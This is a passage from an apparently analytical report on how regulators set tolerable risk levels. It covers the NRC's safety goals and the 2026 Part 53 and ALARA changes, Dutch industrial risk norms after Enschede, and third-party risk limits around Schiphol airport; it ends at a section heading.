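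The ban on litigation kept the experiment out of disputes over particular plants, but it also prevented opponents of nuclear power, who had the strongest motive to find faults in the numbers, from cross-examining anyone about them. Staff instead compared the goals with a few of the NRC's past regulatory decisions and found that the goals would generally have led to the same results. They acknowledged that this finding depended on how they applied the goals, treated uncertainty and weighed everything the goals left out. Those choices left so much room for judgement that the goals could hardly have failed the test.

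At the end of the trial, staff did not want the final statement to include the two health objectives as separate commitments. The ACRS insisted that it should, and the Commission agreed. The ACRS also feared that cost-benefit analysis would come to dominate safety decisions.

The commissioners reached agreement in June 1986 under their retiring chairman, Nunzio Palladino. His successor, Lando Zech, signed the statement that August. Commissioners James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal concurred but added their own views. The Commission had dropped the limit on core melt and instead promised to pursue "reasonable assurance" that no severe core damage accident would happen at an American plant.

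### From 0.1 percent to a yearly risk

The two surviving numbers are the quantitative health objectives. The Commission stated them as percentages, so an analyst has to convert them into yearly risks. The usual figures correspond to about 5 in 10,000 people dying in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 dying of cancer:

Early death: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

Cancer death: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million a year

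The cancer objective is a fifth of the benchmark HSE later used for the public near a new British nuclear station. The objective is an average over everyone within 10 miles, so people close to the site boundary can face a higher risk.

The Commission justified 0.1 percent by saying that people living or working near a plant would then have no special concern about it. It added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. This reasoning explains why 0.1 percent is low enough, but not why 1 percent would be too high.

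Setting the safety goal as a percentage of existing risks also means that the permitted risk from reactors rises if more people die in car crashes, even though nothing about reactors has improved.

Neither objective depends on how many people live nearby, so a plant beside a city can pass as easily as one in farmland. The ACRS pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective was therefore a test of individual risk, even though the Commission had also adopted a goal for society as a whole.

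### The search for a "large release"

To check a plant against the health objectives, analysts have to model the equipment failure, the melting of the core, the response of the containment building, the weather, the evacuation and the doses that neighbours receive. Each step adds uncertainty. In 1987 the ACRS proposed a hierarchy with simpler engineering tests below the health objectives, and the Commission supported it.

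The 1986 statement had already proposed one of these tests for further study: a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Nobody had defined "large", and in 1989 staff suggested it should mean any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The Commission wanted a definition that did not depend on the site, so staff tried to find the amount of radioactivity that could kill at least one person at a representative site.

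They gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the test far stricter than the objective it was supposed to represent. A simple case shows why. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a large release would kill one of them. If that happens once in a million years, the average resident's risk is

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion a year

which is 500 times lower than the objective for early deaths. The ACRS agreed with stopping the work. It reasoned that a large-release test would either replace the existing goals or, if it matched them, add nothing.

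### The substitutes

The NRC uses two other measures instead. The first is the frequency of core damage, which should be less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The Commission had dropped this number from the policy in 1986, but it was later brought back as a working benchmark. The second is the frequency of a large early release, a major escape of radioactivity before the people nearby can evacuate. Its guideline is once in 100,000 reactor-years, which is also the rate if core damage happens once in 10,000 reactor-years and containment fails one time in ten.

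Staff chose the release guideline from existing risk studies, as the level that would ensure plants met the early-death objective. Dividing one by the other shows how much this assumes:

(5 in 10 million) ÷ (1 in 100,000) = 0.05

A plant at the guideline meets the objective if an average person within a mile has at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying when such a release happens.

The core damage benchmark looks less strict when applied to the whole industry. In a fleet of 100 reactors that just met it, core damage would be expected about once a century, and the chance of at least one case in 40 years would be about one in three. That is hard to reconcile with reasonable assurance that core damage will never happen. However, the calculation assumes that reactors only just meet the benchmark, and NRC reviews of a sample of plants suggested that they did better than the health objectives required.

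In the late 1980s reactor designers adopted a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 for new plants, ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark. In 1990 the Commission praised them but declined to make the target a requirement. The British regulator, by contrast, lowered its dose targets when the industry's performance improved.

### A restraint on the regulator

The goals do not bind operators directly. A plant can lawfully run with a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000, although the NRC would expect any change its operator proposed on risk grounds not to increase the risk. The goals constrain the NRC's own staff more, through the "backfit" rule on new requirements for existing plants.

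The NRC can order any change it finds necessary for adequate protection. Any other safety improvement must increase protection substantially and be worth its cost. Staff use the safety goals to screen proposals for a substantial increase. A requirement that would cut the frequency of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly passes. No requirement could achieve that cut at a plant where the frequency is already 3 in 100,000 a year, so staff would need another argument, for example about weak containment or risks that the calculation leaves out. Travers described the goals as guidance on "how far to go" in proposing improvements.

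This gives companies some protection from the endless new demands that Fingleton complained about in British practice. But it relies on the risk estimate. If an analyst has missed a way for the plant to fail, the estimate is too low, and the benefit of a measure against that failure will look too small.

The goals also never defined adequate protection. In 1989 the ACRS proposed that the NRC judge its regulations by whether the plants built under them, taken as a group, met the goals. The Commission replied in 1990 that it determined adequate protection separately for each plant and site and did not need a general definition.

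### Contaminated land and the refusal of 2001

Both health objectives count only deaths. A reactor accident that forced a city to evacuate permanently would hardly affect either number if the evacuation kept deaths low. In 1980 the ACRS discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers but did not propose a limit. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown land contamination to be a major harm to society.

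In 2000 the Commission's staff considered a goal for land contamination but advised against it, because their tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were too weak. They suggested instead that the policy call for no adverse impact on the environment. Travers records that the Commission rejected even this wording and preferred to say it would "consider the need" to minimise such effects.

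A small audience, including the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute and the campaign group Public Citizen, attended a public workshop on the possible changes in 1999. In January 2001 Travers submitted a revised statement, in which he included the softer environmental wording and described the goals as "not limits, but goals". The Commission had already approved most of the changes, but it refused to issue the revised statement. It wanted staff to focus on bringing risk analysis into the regulations and to return later with a more significant revision. The 1986 statement remains unchanged.

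The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima reopened the question of how regulation should treat the loss of land to contamination. Staff offered the Commission three options: do nothing, update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore larger changes, including a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. Most of the ACRS favoured exploring larger changes, while three members preferred the update. In 2013 the Commission chose the update and said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety. Analysts can therefore count lost land as a cost when they assess a new requirement, but the Commission has set no limit on how often a plant may cause such a loss.

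### Part 53: applicants propose the measure

In 2019 Congress called for licensing rules that would suit many kinds of advanced reactor. The NRC responded with Part 53, an optional alternative to its older rules. The final rule came before the commissioners for formal affirmation on 25 March 2026 (NRC, *SRM-M260325*, 2026).

Earlier drafts of Part 53 included the health objectives. Several commenters noted that the Commission told staff in March 2024 to remove them. Under the final rule, an applicant proposes its own measure of the plant's overall risk and a value the plant should meet, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. The health objectives are still one acceptable choice.

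In its response to public comments on the rule, NRC (2026) defended this mainly as a way to allow flexibility. Core damage, for instance, may have no useful meaning in a molten salt reactor. This is a good reason to drop the core damage benchmark, but a weaker reason to drop the health objectives, since a neighbour's risk of death means the same thing for any reactor. The agency also argued that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough", because adequate protection comes from all the rules together, including those on backup safety measures, staffing and quality control.

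Part 53 contains one fixed number for accidents, a dose of 25 rem (250 mSv), which applicants use to design protection against a defined set of accidents. One commenter objected that international bodies recommend 2 to 10 rem for the public in an emergency. The NRC answered that 25 rem was a design tool and not an acceptable dose.

Commenters disagreed about the risk measure. One wanted the health objectives in the rule, arguing that health should rank above efficiency, and another asked the NRC to put a number on acceptable risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to move the whole requirement into guidance. The NRC refused because the requirement was a foundation of the framework. Other commenters warned that the NRC might hold similar applicants to different standards.

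Another commenter thought it unrealistic to expect a company to develop a new risk measure and get it approved within one licence application, when the existing measures had taken the NRC years. It predicted that applicants would fall back on the health objectives. The NRC disagreed and promised further guidance. If the commenter is right, applicants will keep using the old numbers even though they are not compulsory. An applicant that won approval for a looser measure would settle a question of public policy in the review of a single project, without the workshops and national consultation that preceded the 1986 goals.

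The NRC received 152 submissions on Part 53, compared with 24 for HSE's document in 1988. The response was less broad than this total suggests, because one individual sent at least 27 submissions and one company, Hybrid Power Technologies, sent more than 40.

### The end of "as low as reasonably achievable"

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reforming the NRC. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the order described two principles of radiation protection as "flawed" and directed the agency to reconsider them. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. The other is ALARA, the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the legal limits. ALARA is similar to ALARP, but in American nuclear regulation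 it applies mainly to routine exposure, whereas the safety goals mostly concern accidents.

The NRC proposed on 1 July 2026 to remove ALARA from its regulations and keep the dose limits unchanged. Facilities would take set precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. NRC (2026) argued that ALARA could add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that designers of new reactors were trying to meet a standard that kept changing, because people disagree about how much shielding is reasonable. He expected little change at existing plants.

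Nieh's complaint about open-ended demands resembles Fingleton's and has some merit. But without ALARA, protection depends more on the dose limits. The American limit for workers is 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, two and a half times the British one. The NRC says its limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects. That will not reassure people who accept the linear model, under which even doses below the limit carry some risk. Nuclear News describes the unchanged limits as based on that same model.

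In an Associated Press report, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) asked whether doses would creep up towards the limits. The NRC expected its remaining standards and industry practice to prevent this. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), and the NRC planned to finalise its own rule within months.

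*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports a cut of about 38 percent in the NRC's resources for safety inspections of existing large reactors. A rule announced in November limits the ACRS, which proposed the first safety goals, to safety-significant issues such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. Another new rule is meant to resolve the simplest contested licensing hearings in about six months, Newsroom America reported.

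In its *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network counted about 20 simultaneous rulemakings and asked the NRC to assess their combined effect. The request is reasonable because a risk estimate depends on assumptions about maintenance, inspection and review. If these practices weaken, a plant's real risk can rise while its calculated risk stays the same.

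### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. The order did not bind the NRC, an independent agency, but the Commission chose to follow its spirit. The NRC's position in 2026 is much weaker.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president may dismiss the heads of multimember agencies without giving a cause. When the administration dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, it told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress restrict such dismissals to cases of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

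Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the bodies likely to come under presidential control (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The legal scholar Ari Peskoe cautioned that the ruling does not explicitly end the protection of commissioners at the federal energy regulator, and that dismissing one might still lead to a court case. The same may be true of the NRC, but a commissioner who resists the White House now has a much weaker legal defence.

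Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who can be removed by the president are accountable to the president, and through the president to the people. This is a serious argument when applied to tolerable risk levels, because choosing a level is a value judgement and nobody elects the commissioners. Fingleton made a similar case for giving the decision to British ministers, but he wanted them to define the level openly. A president can use the threat of dismissal to change how much risk the NRC accepts without publishing or defending a number.

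## Dutch industrial sites: norms set by ministers and parliament

Dutch ministers chose the tolerable risk levels for hazardous industrial sites themselves and published them in policy documents sent to parliament, most importantly in 1989. Fingleton later recommended a similar approach for Britain. These levels did not become generally binding until 2004, four years after a fireworks explosion in the city of Enschede.

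### A country without room for safety distances

The traditional protection against a dangerous site was distance. Ale (2023), in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands*, traces Dutch policy back to 1807, when a barge loaded with gunpowder exploded in the centre of Leiden and killed 151 people. An imperial decree of 1810 allowed the most dangerous works only if they were far enough from houses that an accident could not harm the neighbours. Ale helped make the modern policy from its early stages, so his history is partly an insider's account.

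By the 1970s the Netherlands no longer had enough empty land for planners to keep every home outside the reach of the worst possible accident, so they had to consider how likely that accident was (Suddle, 2012, *The transport of dangerous goods on infrastructure in The Netherlands*).

Flood engineers had already made this change. In the 1930s two civil servants, Van Veen and Wemelsfelder, began calculating dike heights from statistics of water levels. Until then, builders had customarily made dikes slightly higher than the last flood. Oostendorp, Lemkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, report that the government was warned in 1939, and again after the war, that the dikes in the south-west were too weak. It adopted the statistical approach only after the 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people. The highest permitted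 chance of water rising above the dikes on the vulnerable coast became 1 in 10,000 a year.

Risk norms for industry also followed disasters. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant's Dutch part-owner insisted that such an accident was impossible in the Netherlands. The next year an explosion at a plant in Beek, in the south of the country, killed 14. Rotterdam was meanwhile debating whether to admit tankers of liquefied natural gas, and people imagined gas clouds exploding with the force of an atomic bomb. Oostendorp and colleagues trace the demand to "put some numbers" on industrial danger to this debate.

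About two million people lived in the Rijnmond, the area between Rotterdam and the sea, which then had a third of Europe's refinery capacity. A Shell director told them they could choose between accepting the risk and being unemployed. The regional authority set up a safety committee for local residents. The committee commissioned a study of six hazardous installations, modelled on the British study of Canvey Island. The consultants showed that they could calculate the risks of a chemical plant, but the work was slow and expensive. The environment ministry paid for software to speed it up, but the chemical companies refused to contribute because, according to Ale, they did not want to help build weapons for the "enemy".

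### When a search for safer alternatives may stop

The first national norms came out of a dispute about liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a fuel for cars and a raw material for the chemical industry. Low taxes had made it popular with drivers, and applications to open filling stations rose sharply. In 1978 the chief environmental inspector issued an interim rule based on distance. It allowed no homes within 25 metres of a station's storage tank or filling point, at most two between 25 and 50 metres away, eight between 50 and 100, and 15 between 100 and 150. The inspector did not state what risk the rule left for the residents it allowed.

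The ministries disagreed about how to import and transport the gas. The environment ministry wanted a single import terminal near Rotterdam and a pipeline to carry the gas inland. The transport and economic ministries wanted companies to choose their own ports and routes. A 1979 policy document hid the disagreement by using a Dutch phrase that could mean either "a terminal" or "only one terminal". A second terminal opened, and the pipeline was never built.

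A working committee that took over the problem in 1980 noticed a difficulty in the environment ministry's position. If safety alone decided between the alternatives, the country would have to choose not to import LPG at all, since that was one of them. The only way to avoid this was to establish that some remaining risk was acceptable given the benefits. The committee's chairman, Gruijters, asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop at some point. The answer was that it could, if the government set a general limit that did not depend on the merits of LPG.

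The Dutch government set limits for individual and group (societal) risk in a memorandum on LPG, which the environment minister presented to the lower house of parliament in February 1984, also on behalf of the economic and transport ministries. About 800 filling stations exceeded the limits. The government had money to deal with only 204 of them and left the other 600 or so for a later inventory of risk problems, which officials did not draw up until after the Enschede fireworks disaster of 2000.

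### The norms of 1989

Ministers extended the approach from LPG to other hazards in "Premises for Risk Management". They sent a preliminary version to parliament in 1985. The full version followed in 1989, as an appendix to the national environmental plan, according to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Not all risks are equal* (1995). Ale gives three reasons for the document. Ministers wanted government agencies to measure risks in the same way. They wanted to reflect the fact that the public worried more about the size of a disaster than about its probability. They also hoped that if parliament agreed to one approach, neighbours and companies would stop fighting over each permit in court.

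The limit on individual risk for a new site was 1 in a million a year, the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The usual explanation starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children between about 10 and 14, of whom about 1 in 10,000 died each year. A hazardous site should add no more than one percent to that:

0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million a year

Because the limit is based on the group with the lowest death rate, it is strict for adults, whose existing risk of death is much higher. The one percent was a choice, as was the NRC's 0.1 percent. A minister who preferred ten percent could have used the same death rate to justify 1 in 100,000, which was the limit for existing sites. The limit there was looser because moving a factory or demolishing a street costs far more than leaving a field empty, though this does not reduce the risk to people living nearby.

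The ministers also set a "negligible" level for individual risk, at 1 in 100 million a year. *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* describes a plan under which risks between the maximum and the negligible level had to fall to the negligible level within one generation. A new site that only just met its limit would have had to become a hundred times safer. If all of the country's roughly 15 million people had been exposed to the maximum risk for new sites, 15 would have been expected to die each year, compared with one about every seven years at the negligible level. In October 1993 the environment minister wrote to parliament about how to treat negligible risk, and the government gave up the level as a target for industrial accidents.

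Officials knew little about the risks of most activities outside the chemical industry, so they could not predict what the norms would mean for permits and building plans. The ministers therefore published the numbers and postponed making them binding.

### The line for group risk

The norm for group risk was a line on an FN curve that falls with the square of the number killed. For an industrial site, the highest yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people is

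F = 1 / (1,000 × N²), for 10 or more deaths

Suppose a storage tank has a 1 in 2 million chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would kill everyone within reach, currently 20 people. The line allows a yearly chance of 1 in 400,000 for 20 deaths, so the tank passes by a factor of five. A developer then builds flats for 40 more people within reach. The line allows only 1 in 3.6 million for 60 deaths, so the site now exceeds it by a factor of 1.8, although the tank has not changed. The flats still meet the limit on individual risk, since no resident has more than a 1 in 2 million chance of being killed each year.

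The site could have at most 44 people within reach of the explosion. If the operator halved the chance of an explosion, the limit would rise only to 63, because the permitted chance falls with the square of the number of people. That is enough for the 60 residents, so either the operator or the developer could solve the problem, and the norm does not determine which of them should pay.

For the transport of dangerous goods, the government later set a norm that allows accidents with the same death toll ten times as often, so one that kills 60 people may happen once in 360,000 years. The same explosion on a railway would easily meet this norm. The norm applies separately to each kilometre of route, so a train that crosses five kilometres of city can add five times as much risk as the norm allows for one kilometre.

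Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, points out that the government did not use the square for floods. Its cost-benefit analyses of dikes counted 1,000 deaths exactly 1,000 times as much as one. He argues that cost-benefit reasoning suits group risk, because a group-risk norm is meant to direct money to where it prevents the most harm. On this view, a hazard that is unusually expensive to reduce should have a looser norm. A limit on individual risk is instead meant to treat people equally.

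### What parliament did

Parliament debated the norms through policy documents from ministers rather than a bill, in which members could have amended the number. The documents included the 1989 text and two letters the environment minister sent in October 1993. A committee of the lower house discussed the policy with the minister that December.

Members of parliament influenced how strictly the norms applied. *Risico-normering vervoer gevaarlijke stoffen* (Tweede Kamer, 1996), a government memorandum on transport risks, records that ministers had made the norms more flexible since 1993, partly because of discussions with the lower house. Some members opposed loosening them. In a mid-1990s debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the MP Vos objected to a plan to raise the limit on radiation from a single source from 0.04 to 0.1 mSv a year. She said that the house had endorsed the previous minister's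 decision to treat radiation like other environmental risks. Under HSE's assumptions about cancer risk, 0.1 mSv corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million a year, so the plan was hard to reconcile with one limit for all hazards.

The ministries were also unusually frank in the transport memorandum about how they chose a number. Officials estimated the risk at about 3,000 places along roads, railways and waterways, then looked for a norm that would expose the worst problems without putting too many places over the limit. They wrote that the choice was "not on principle but pragmatic". They consulted shippers, the railways, the chemical industry, environmental organisations and local authorities. The norm for individual risk was 1 in a million a year, the same number that the 1989 policy had justified by children's death rates. Since the two methods were so different, at least one of them probably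 did not determine the figure.

### "Risk is more than just a number"

The strongest criticism of the norms came from a committee of the Health Council of the Netherlands, the government's scientific advisory body. The committee's members came from universities, the national public health institute, Shell and DSM, the chemical company whose plant had exploded at Beek. The council's *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) credits the government's approach with bringing industrial risk to the centre of politics, but repeats the objections the committee had raised a year earlier.

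The committee's main complaint was that a fixed limit leaves out the benefits. If a site that exceeds the limit must close or improve regardless of what it contributes to society, the authorities formally cannot consider whether the risk is worth taking. The committee also doubted that the same numerical limit gave equal protection, because officials calculated individual risk differently for chemicals, radiation and major accidents. The policy also didn't deal properly with several risks in one place. A family living near five plants, each at the limit of 1 in a million, has a combined risk of 5 in a million even though every plant complies.

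Group risk was meant to represent how much a disaster would disrupt society. The committee thought a count of deaths was too crude for that, and it found no empirical basis for lowering the permitted frequency with the square of the number killed. A toxic leak that drove a whole town from its homes without killing anyone would not appear on the FN curve. The American safety goals have the same gap, since they leave out contaminated land.

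The committee accepted strict norms as one option for routine problems. For decisions of great importance to society, such as the development of Rotterdam's port, it wanted the government to bring the parties together first. Each party would explain what benefits the activity brought, who would bear the risk and what distribution it considered fair.

Defenders of the norms had good answers to part of this criticism. Discussing the benefits of every project would have revived the disputes over individual permits that ministers had hoped to end, and well-organised companies would usually have had the advantage. A published limit lets a neighbour object to a factory without proving that it is useless. Oostendorp and colleagues cite the view that defining risk as probability and effect brought the public debate back to realistic proportions. The transport memorandum also partly addressed the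 complaint about benefits by letting authorities exceed the group-risk value if they gave reasons and, in special cases, the individual limit if the ministries approved.

These answers do not justify the square, because although ministers could defend a steep line as a political judgement about disasters, they had no evidence that public aversion to large accidents follows that particular curve. In 2003 a report published by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, accepted more of the criticism. It proposed a "risk ladder" for sorting different types of problem, so that politicians could deliberately weigh equal protection for everyone against its cost.

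### Enschede and the 2004 decree

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede and killed 23 people. "Premises for Risk Management" had set out risk norms 11 years earlier, but they were still mostly policy rather than law. Officials compiled the list of places where risks exceeded the norms, including the filling stations left over from the 1980s, only after the disaster.

In February 2002, the government published a draft decree on industrial sites in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2002). The draft tied individual risk, now called "location-based risk", to a limit value under the environmental management act, but defined group risk only as a quantity to calculate, the yearly chance that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people die. Parliament had passed the act that allowed the government to set limits by decree, and ministers set the number.

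The final decree of 2004 kept this division. A local authority could no longer permit new homes, schools or hospitals where the individual risk from a site was above 1 in a million a year. The group-risk line became an "orientation value", and an authority could approve a plan that exceeded it if it justified the decision and took legal responsibility for it.

This leaves the harder judgement to the municipality, which has some advantages because councillors know the area and local voters can remove them. But a municipality that wants new housing is judging the risk of its own plan, and the future residents of the flats do not yet vote there. A national minister would be less tempted by any single project, but might want more housing just as much.

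### Homes, trains and calculations

The cost of clearing homes around existing sites is hard to justify by the number of lives saved. If 40,000 people lived above the limit, with an average risk of 3 in a million a year, there would be 0.12 expected deaths a year, or about one every eight years. If the government valued a prevented death at €3 million, removing the entire risk would be worth €360,000 a year, which would not pay for clearing many houses. The case for clearing them has to rest on fairness, because nobody should have to bear a much higher risk than other people for the sake of cheap fuel. Whether that is worth the money is a political question, which was settled in practice in the 1980s when the government ran out of money after 204 stations.

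Group risk was harder to control. Suddle counted 40 to 50 places on transport routes where it was above the orientation value. Many were railway junctions in cities, where national planning policy encouraged more building. More traffic could also raise the risk without any new decision. The transport of flammable gases grew by 90 to 100 percent between 2003 and 2004, and the risk of the accident that contributes most to the calculated group risk grew in proportion. European rules on the free movement of goods made it hard for the authorities to restrict the trains.

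Suddle wanted to replace the general norm with an assessment of each project, including a British-style test of whether further safety measures were reasonable. He thought Dutch officials tended to stop discussing safety once a plan met the norm, and that such a test would keep the discussion open. He acknowledged that it would be difficult to introduce into the Dutch legal system.

Whether a site complies also depends on how its risk is calculated. The government made the software that grew out of the Rijnmond study compulsory for permit applications, and it distributed a standard model for transport. The Health Council's committee had objected that approved models could not reflect the variety of real sites. The argument for a compulsory model is that methods can differ widely, and applicants who were free to choose would have reason to pick the one that gave the lowest risk. *Risk validation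 by the regulator in Seveso companies* (Lindhout and Reniers, 2017) cites an exercise in which teams from several European countries calculated the risk of the same imaginary plant and obtained very different results. A single model treats applicants alike, although all their calculations may then share the same error.

Lindhout spent 13 years inspecting Dutch plants under the European directive on major accident hazards. He found that company risk assessments were elaborate but incomplete. Companies had ignored known dangers and had weak evidence for the probabilities they stated. This is one inspector's experience, not a survey. But if it is typical, a calculated risk just below 1 in a million is poor evidence that the real risk is below that level, because the calculation excludes any accident the company left out.

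### The 2014 review and the 2024 act

Parliament later asked the government to examine whether one policy could cover many kinds of risk. The Ministry of Infrastructure and the Environment began a review and invited foreign experts to a conference in April 2014. In its conference report, *Explicitly dealing with safety* (2014), one researcher recommended that parliament set up its own risk committee to encourage proportionate responses after disasters.

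The review produced ten principles, which the ministry, now called IenW, tested in a further programme from 2015 to 2018. According to IenW, the list began with a transparent political decision process and a clear division of responsibility between government, companies and citizens. The review also concluded that an activity's benefits, and how its benefits and burdens are distributed, could sometimes matter more than strictly applying a general norm such as 1 in a million. The Health Council's committee had argued much the same 18 years earlier.

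The binding limit nevertheless survived when the rules on industrial risk were merged into a general law on the physical environment, the Environment and Planning Act. Parliament agreed to the merger in 2016, but problems with implementation and computer systems delayed it until 1 January 2024. The limit is still 1 in a million a year for homes, schools and hospitals near hazardous sites.

For group risk, the new rules rely less on the FN line. They define "attention areas" around a site, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors unless their buildings have extra protection. A council can see on a map whether a planned school lies inside one. The areas depend mainly on how far an accident could reach, so the Dutch have partly returned to the safety distances they once had no room for. However, a council may still build inside an attention area if it considers how to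 protect the people there.

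## Schiphol airport: risk limits for residents after the 1992 Bijlmer crash

On 4 October 1992 an El Al Boeing 747 cargo aircraft took off from Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, and crashed into flats in the Bijlmer district. The crash killed 39 people on the ground, according to *Costs and Benefits of Land Use Restrictions near Airports*. The Dutch government was planning to expand the airport, but because of public alarm it decided to re-examine the danger to the surroundings first. It asked the research institute RAND for a study. *Airport Growth and Safety* (Hillestad, Solomon and colleagues, 1993) drew on both risk estimates and public opinion.

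Third-party risk, the risk to people on the ground, is usually tiny. In a 2003 letter to parliament, *Planologische kernbeslissing Schiphol en omgeving*, the Dutch environment ministry (VROM) put the worldwide toll of air accidents in an average year at about 1,500 people on board and 35 on the ground. The risk is higher near a large airport, because take-off and landing account for about 70 percent of a flight's accident risk but only 6 percent of its duration. Unlike passengers, who choose to fly, the people in the Bijlmer flats had not chosen to live with more flights overhead.

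### From crash rates to contours

In 1992 the national aerospace laboratory, NLR, developed a computer model of third-party risk. It combines the accident rate per movement (a take-off or landing), the locations of crashes relative to the runway and flight path, and the area a crash destroys, which is larger for heavier aircraft.

Schiphol has had too few accidents to calculate a reliable rate from them alone, so NLR uses records from comparable airports. *Effectiviteit externe veiligheidsbeleid luchthaven Schiphol* (Bijsterbosch and Vinkx, 2018), an evaluation by the consultancy To70 for the infrastructure ministry, includes a separate count for ten large European airports. Between 2003 and 2017, two aircraft crashed short of the runway in 27.2 million approaches, a rate of 0.073 per million that one more crash would have raised by half.

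Suppose 100,000 aircraft a year land on one runway, and 2 percent of the crashes short of it fall in a particular square kilometre, evenly spread. An average crash destroys about 0.8 hectares, according to Post, Kooi and Weijts (2005), in *Ontwikkeling van het groepsrisico rond Schiphol, 1990-2010*. A square kilometre is 100 hectares, so a crash there has a 0.8 percent chance of hitting a given house. If it kills everyone in the destroyed area, the individual risk at the house is

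100,000 × 0.073/1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.008 = about 1.2 in a million a year

In a square kilometre closer to the runway, where 20 percent of these crashes fall, the risk is about 12 in a million. Analysts repeat the calculation for every spot, add the risk from the other runways and from take-offs, and join points of equal risk to form contours. At Schiphol, the contours for 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million run out from the runways in long strips.

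The model is less reliable far from the airport. It puts all the traffic from one direction on a single path, but air traffic controllers spread the aircraft out before the final approach. The model therefore shows risk concentrated in towns such as Leiden when in practice it is not.

If the number of landings doubles and the accident rate stays the same, the risk doubles. The government was planning for rapid growth, so it could keep risk constant only if flying became much safer or aircraft flew over fewer people.

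### A promise with several measures

The government had promised in 1990, two years before the crash, that third-party risk around Schiphol would not get worse. By 1995, calculations showed that neither individual nor group risk would meet this condition, even with a fifth runway.

The cabinet nevertheless repeated the promise in the national planning decision of 1995, which aimed both to strengthen Schiphol as an international hub and to improve the living environment around it. Parliament had more influence on this text than on the industrial risk norms of 1989. It voted on amending motions in June, and the ministers then sent it a revised version, Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Planologische Kernbeslissing Schiphol en omgeving* (1995). A narrow majority had backed a motion for firmer, quantified environmental limits. Tweede Kamer's *Planologische Kernbeslissing Schiphol en Omgeving*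 (1995) records the Green MP Rosenmöller's complaint in debate that ministers had not fully carried it out.

The planning decision set no safety norm for the years before the fifth runway opened. Flights roughly doubled, from 207,000 in 1990 to 410,000 in 2002. The decision did cap passengers at 44 million a year and freight at 3.3 million tonnes, but the airport grew faster than planners had expected. Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Eindevaluatie PKB Schiphol en Omgeving* (2003) explains that the government dropped these ceilings because it wanted to limit the effects of air traffic, and passenger numbers were a poor measure of those effects.

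For the period after the new runway opened, the cabinet measured the promise by "summed weighted risk", the sum of the individual risks at all homes inside the 1-in-a-million contour. The government could therefore lower the total by demolishing the most exposed homes. Ten homes with a risk of 60 in a million contribute as much as 500 homes with a risk of 1.2 in a million. By demolishing the ten, the government could let the risk at 500 others rise from just below 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million without raising the total. The environment ministry later acknowledged that this system did not hinder growth, because the government had chosen to demolish more homes instead.

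A new chapter of the aviation act, passed by parliament in 2002, replaced the planning decision in February 2003, when the fifth runway opened. It changed the measure to the number of homes inside the 1-in-a-million contour, which could not exceed the 1990 number. Analysts using NLR's model put the 1990 number at 774. The first decrees allowed a margin of ten homes, and the 2004 version came to 781.

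| Measure of the promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1990: risk must not get worse | Calculations in 1995 showed that the airport would not comply |
| 1995: summed risk at homes inside the contours | Achievable by demolishing homes |
| 2003: number of homes inside the 1-in-a-million contour | 774 for 1990, 781 under the 2004 decree |
| Later recalculation of the same measure | Ceiling of 3,300 homes, about 1,000 forecast for 2018 |

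Schiphol's growth prevented the government from keeping its original promise. The environment ministry's letter quotes a 2001 report by the public health institute, RIVM, which found that all the risk measures in the planning decision had worsened over the previous ten years. The government could keep the later version of the promise because it had chosen a different measure, aircraft had become safer, and the new runway was in a relatively empty area.

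### The cap on risk weight

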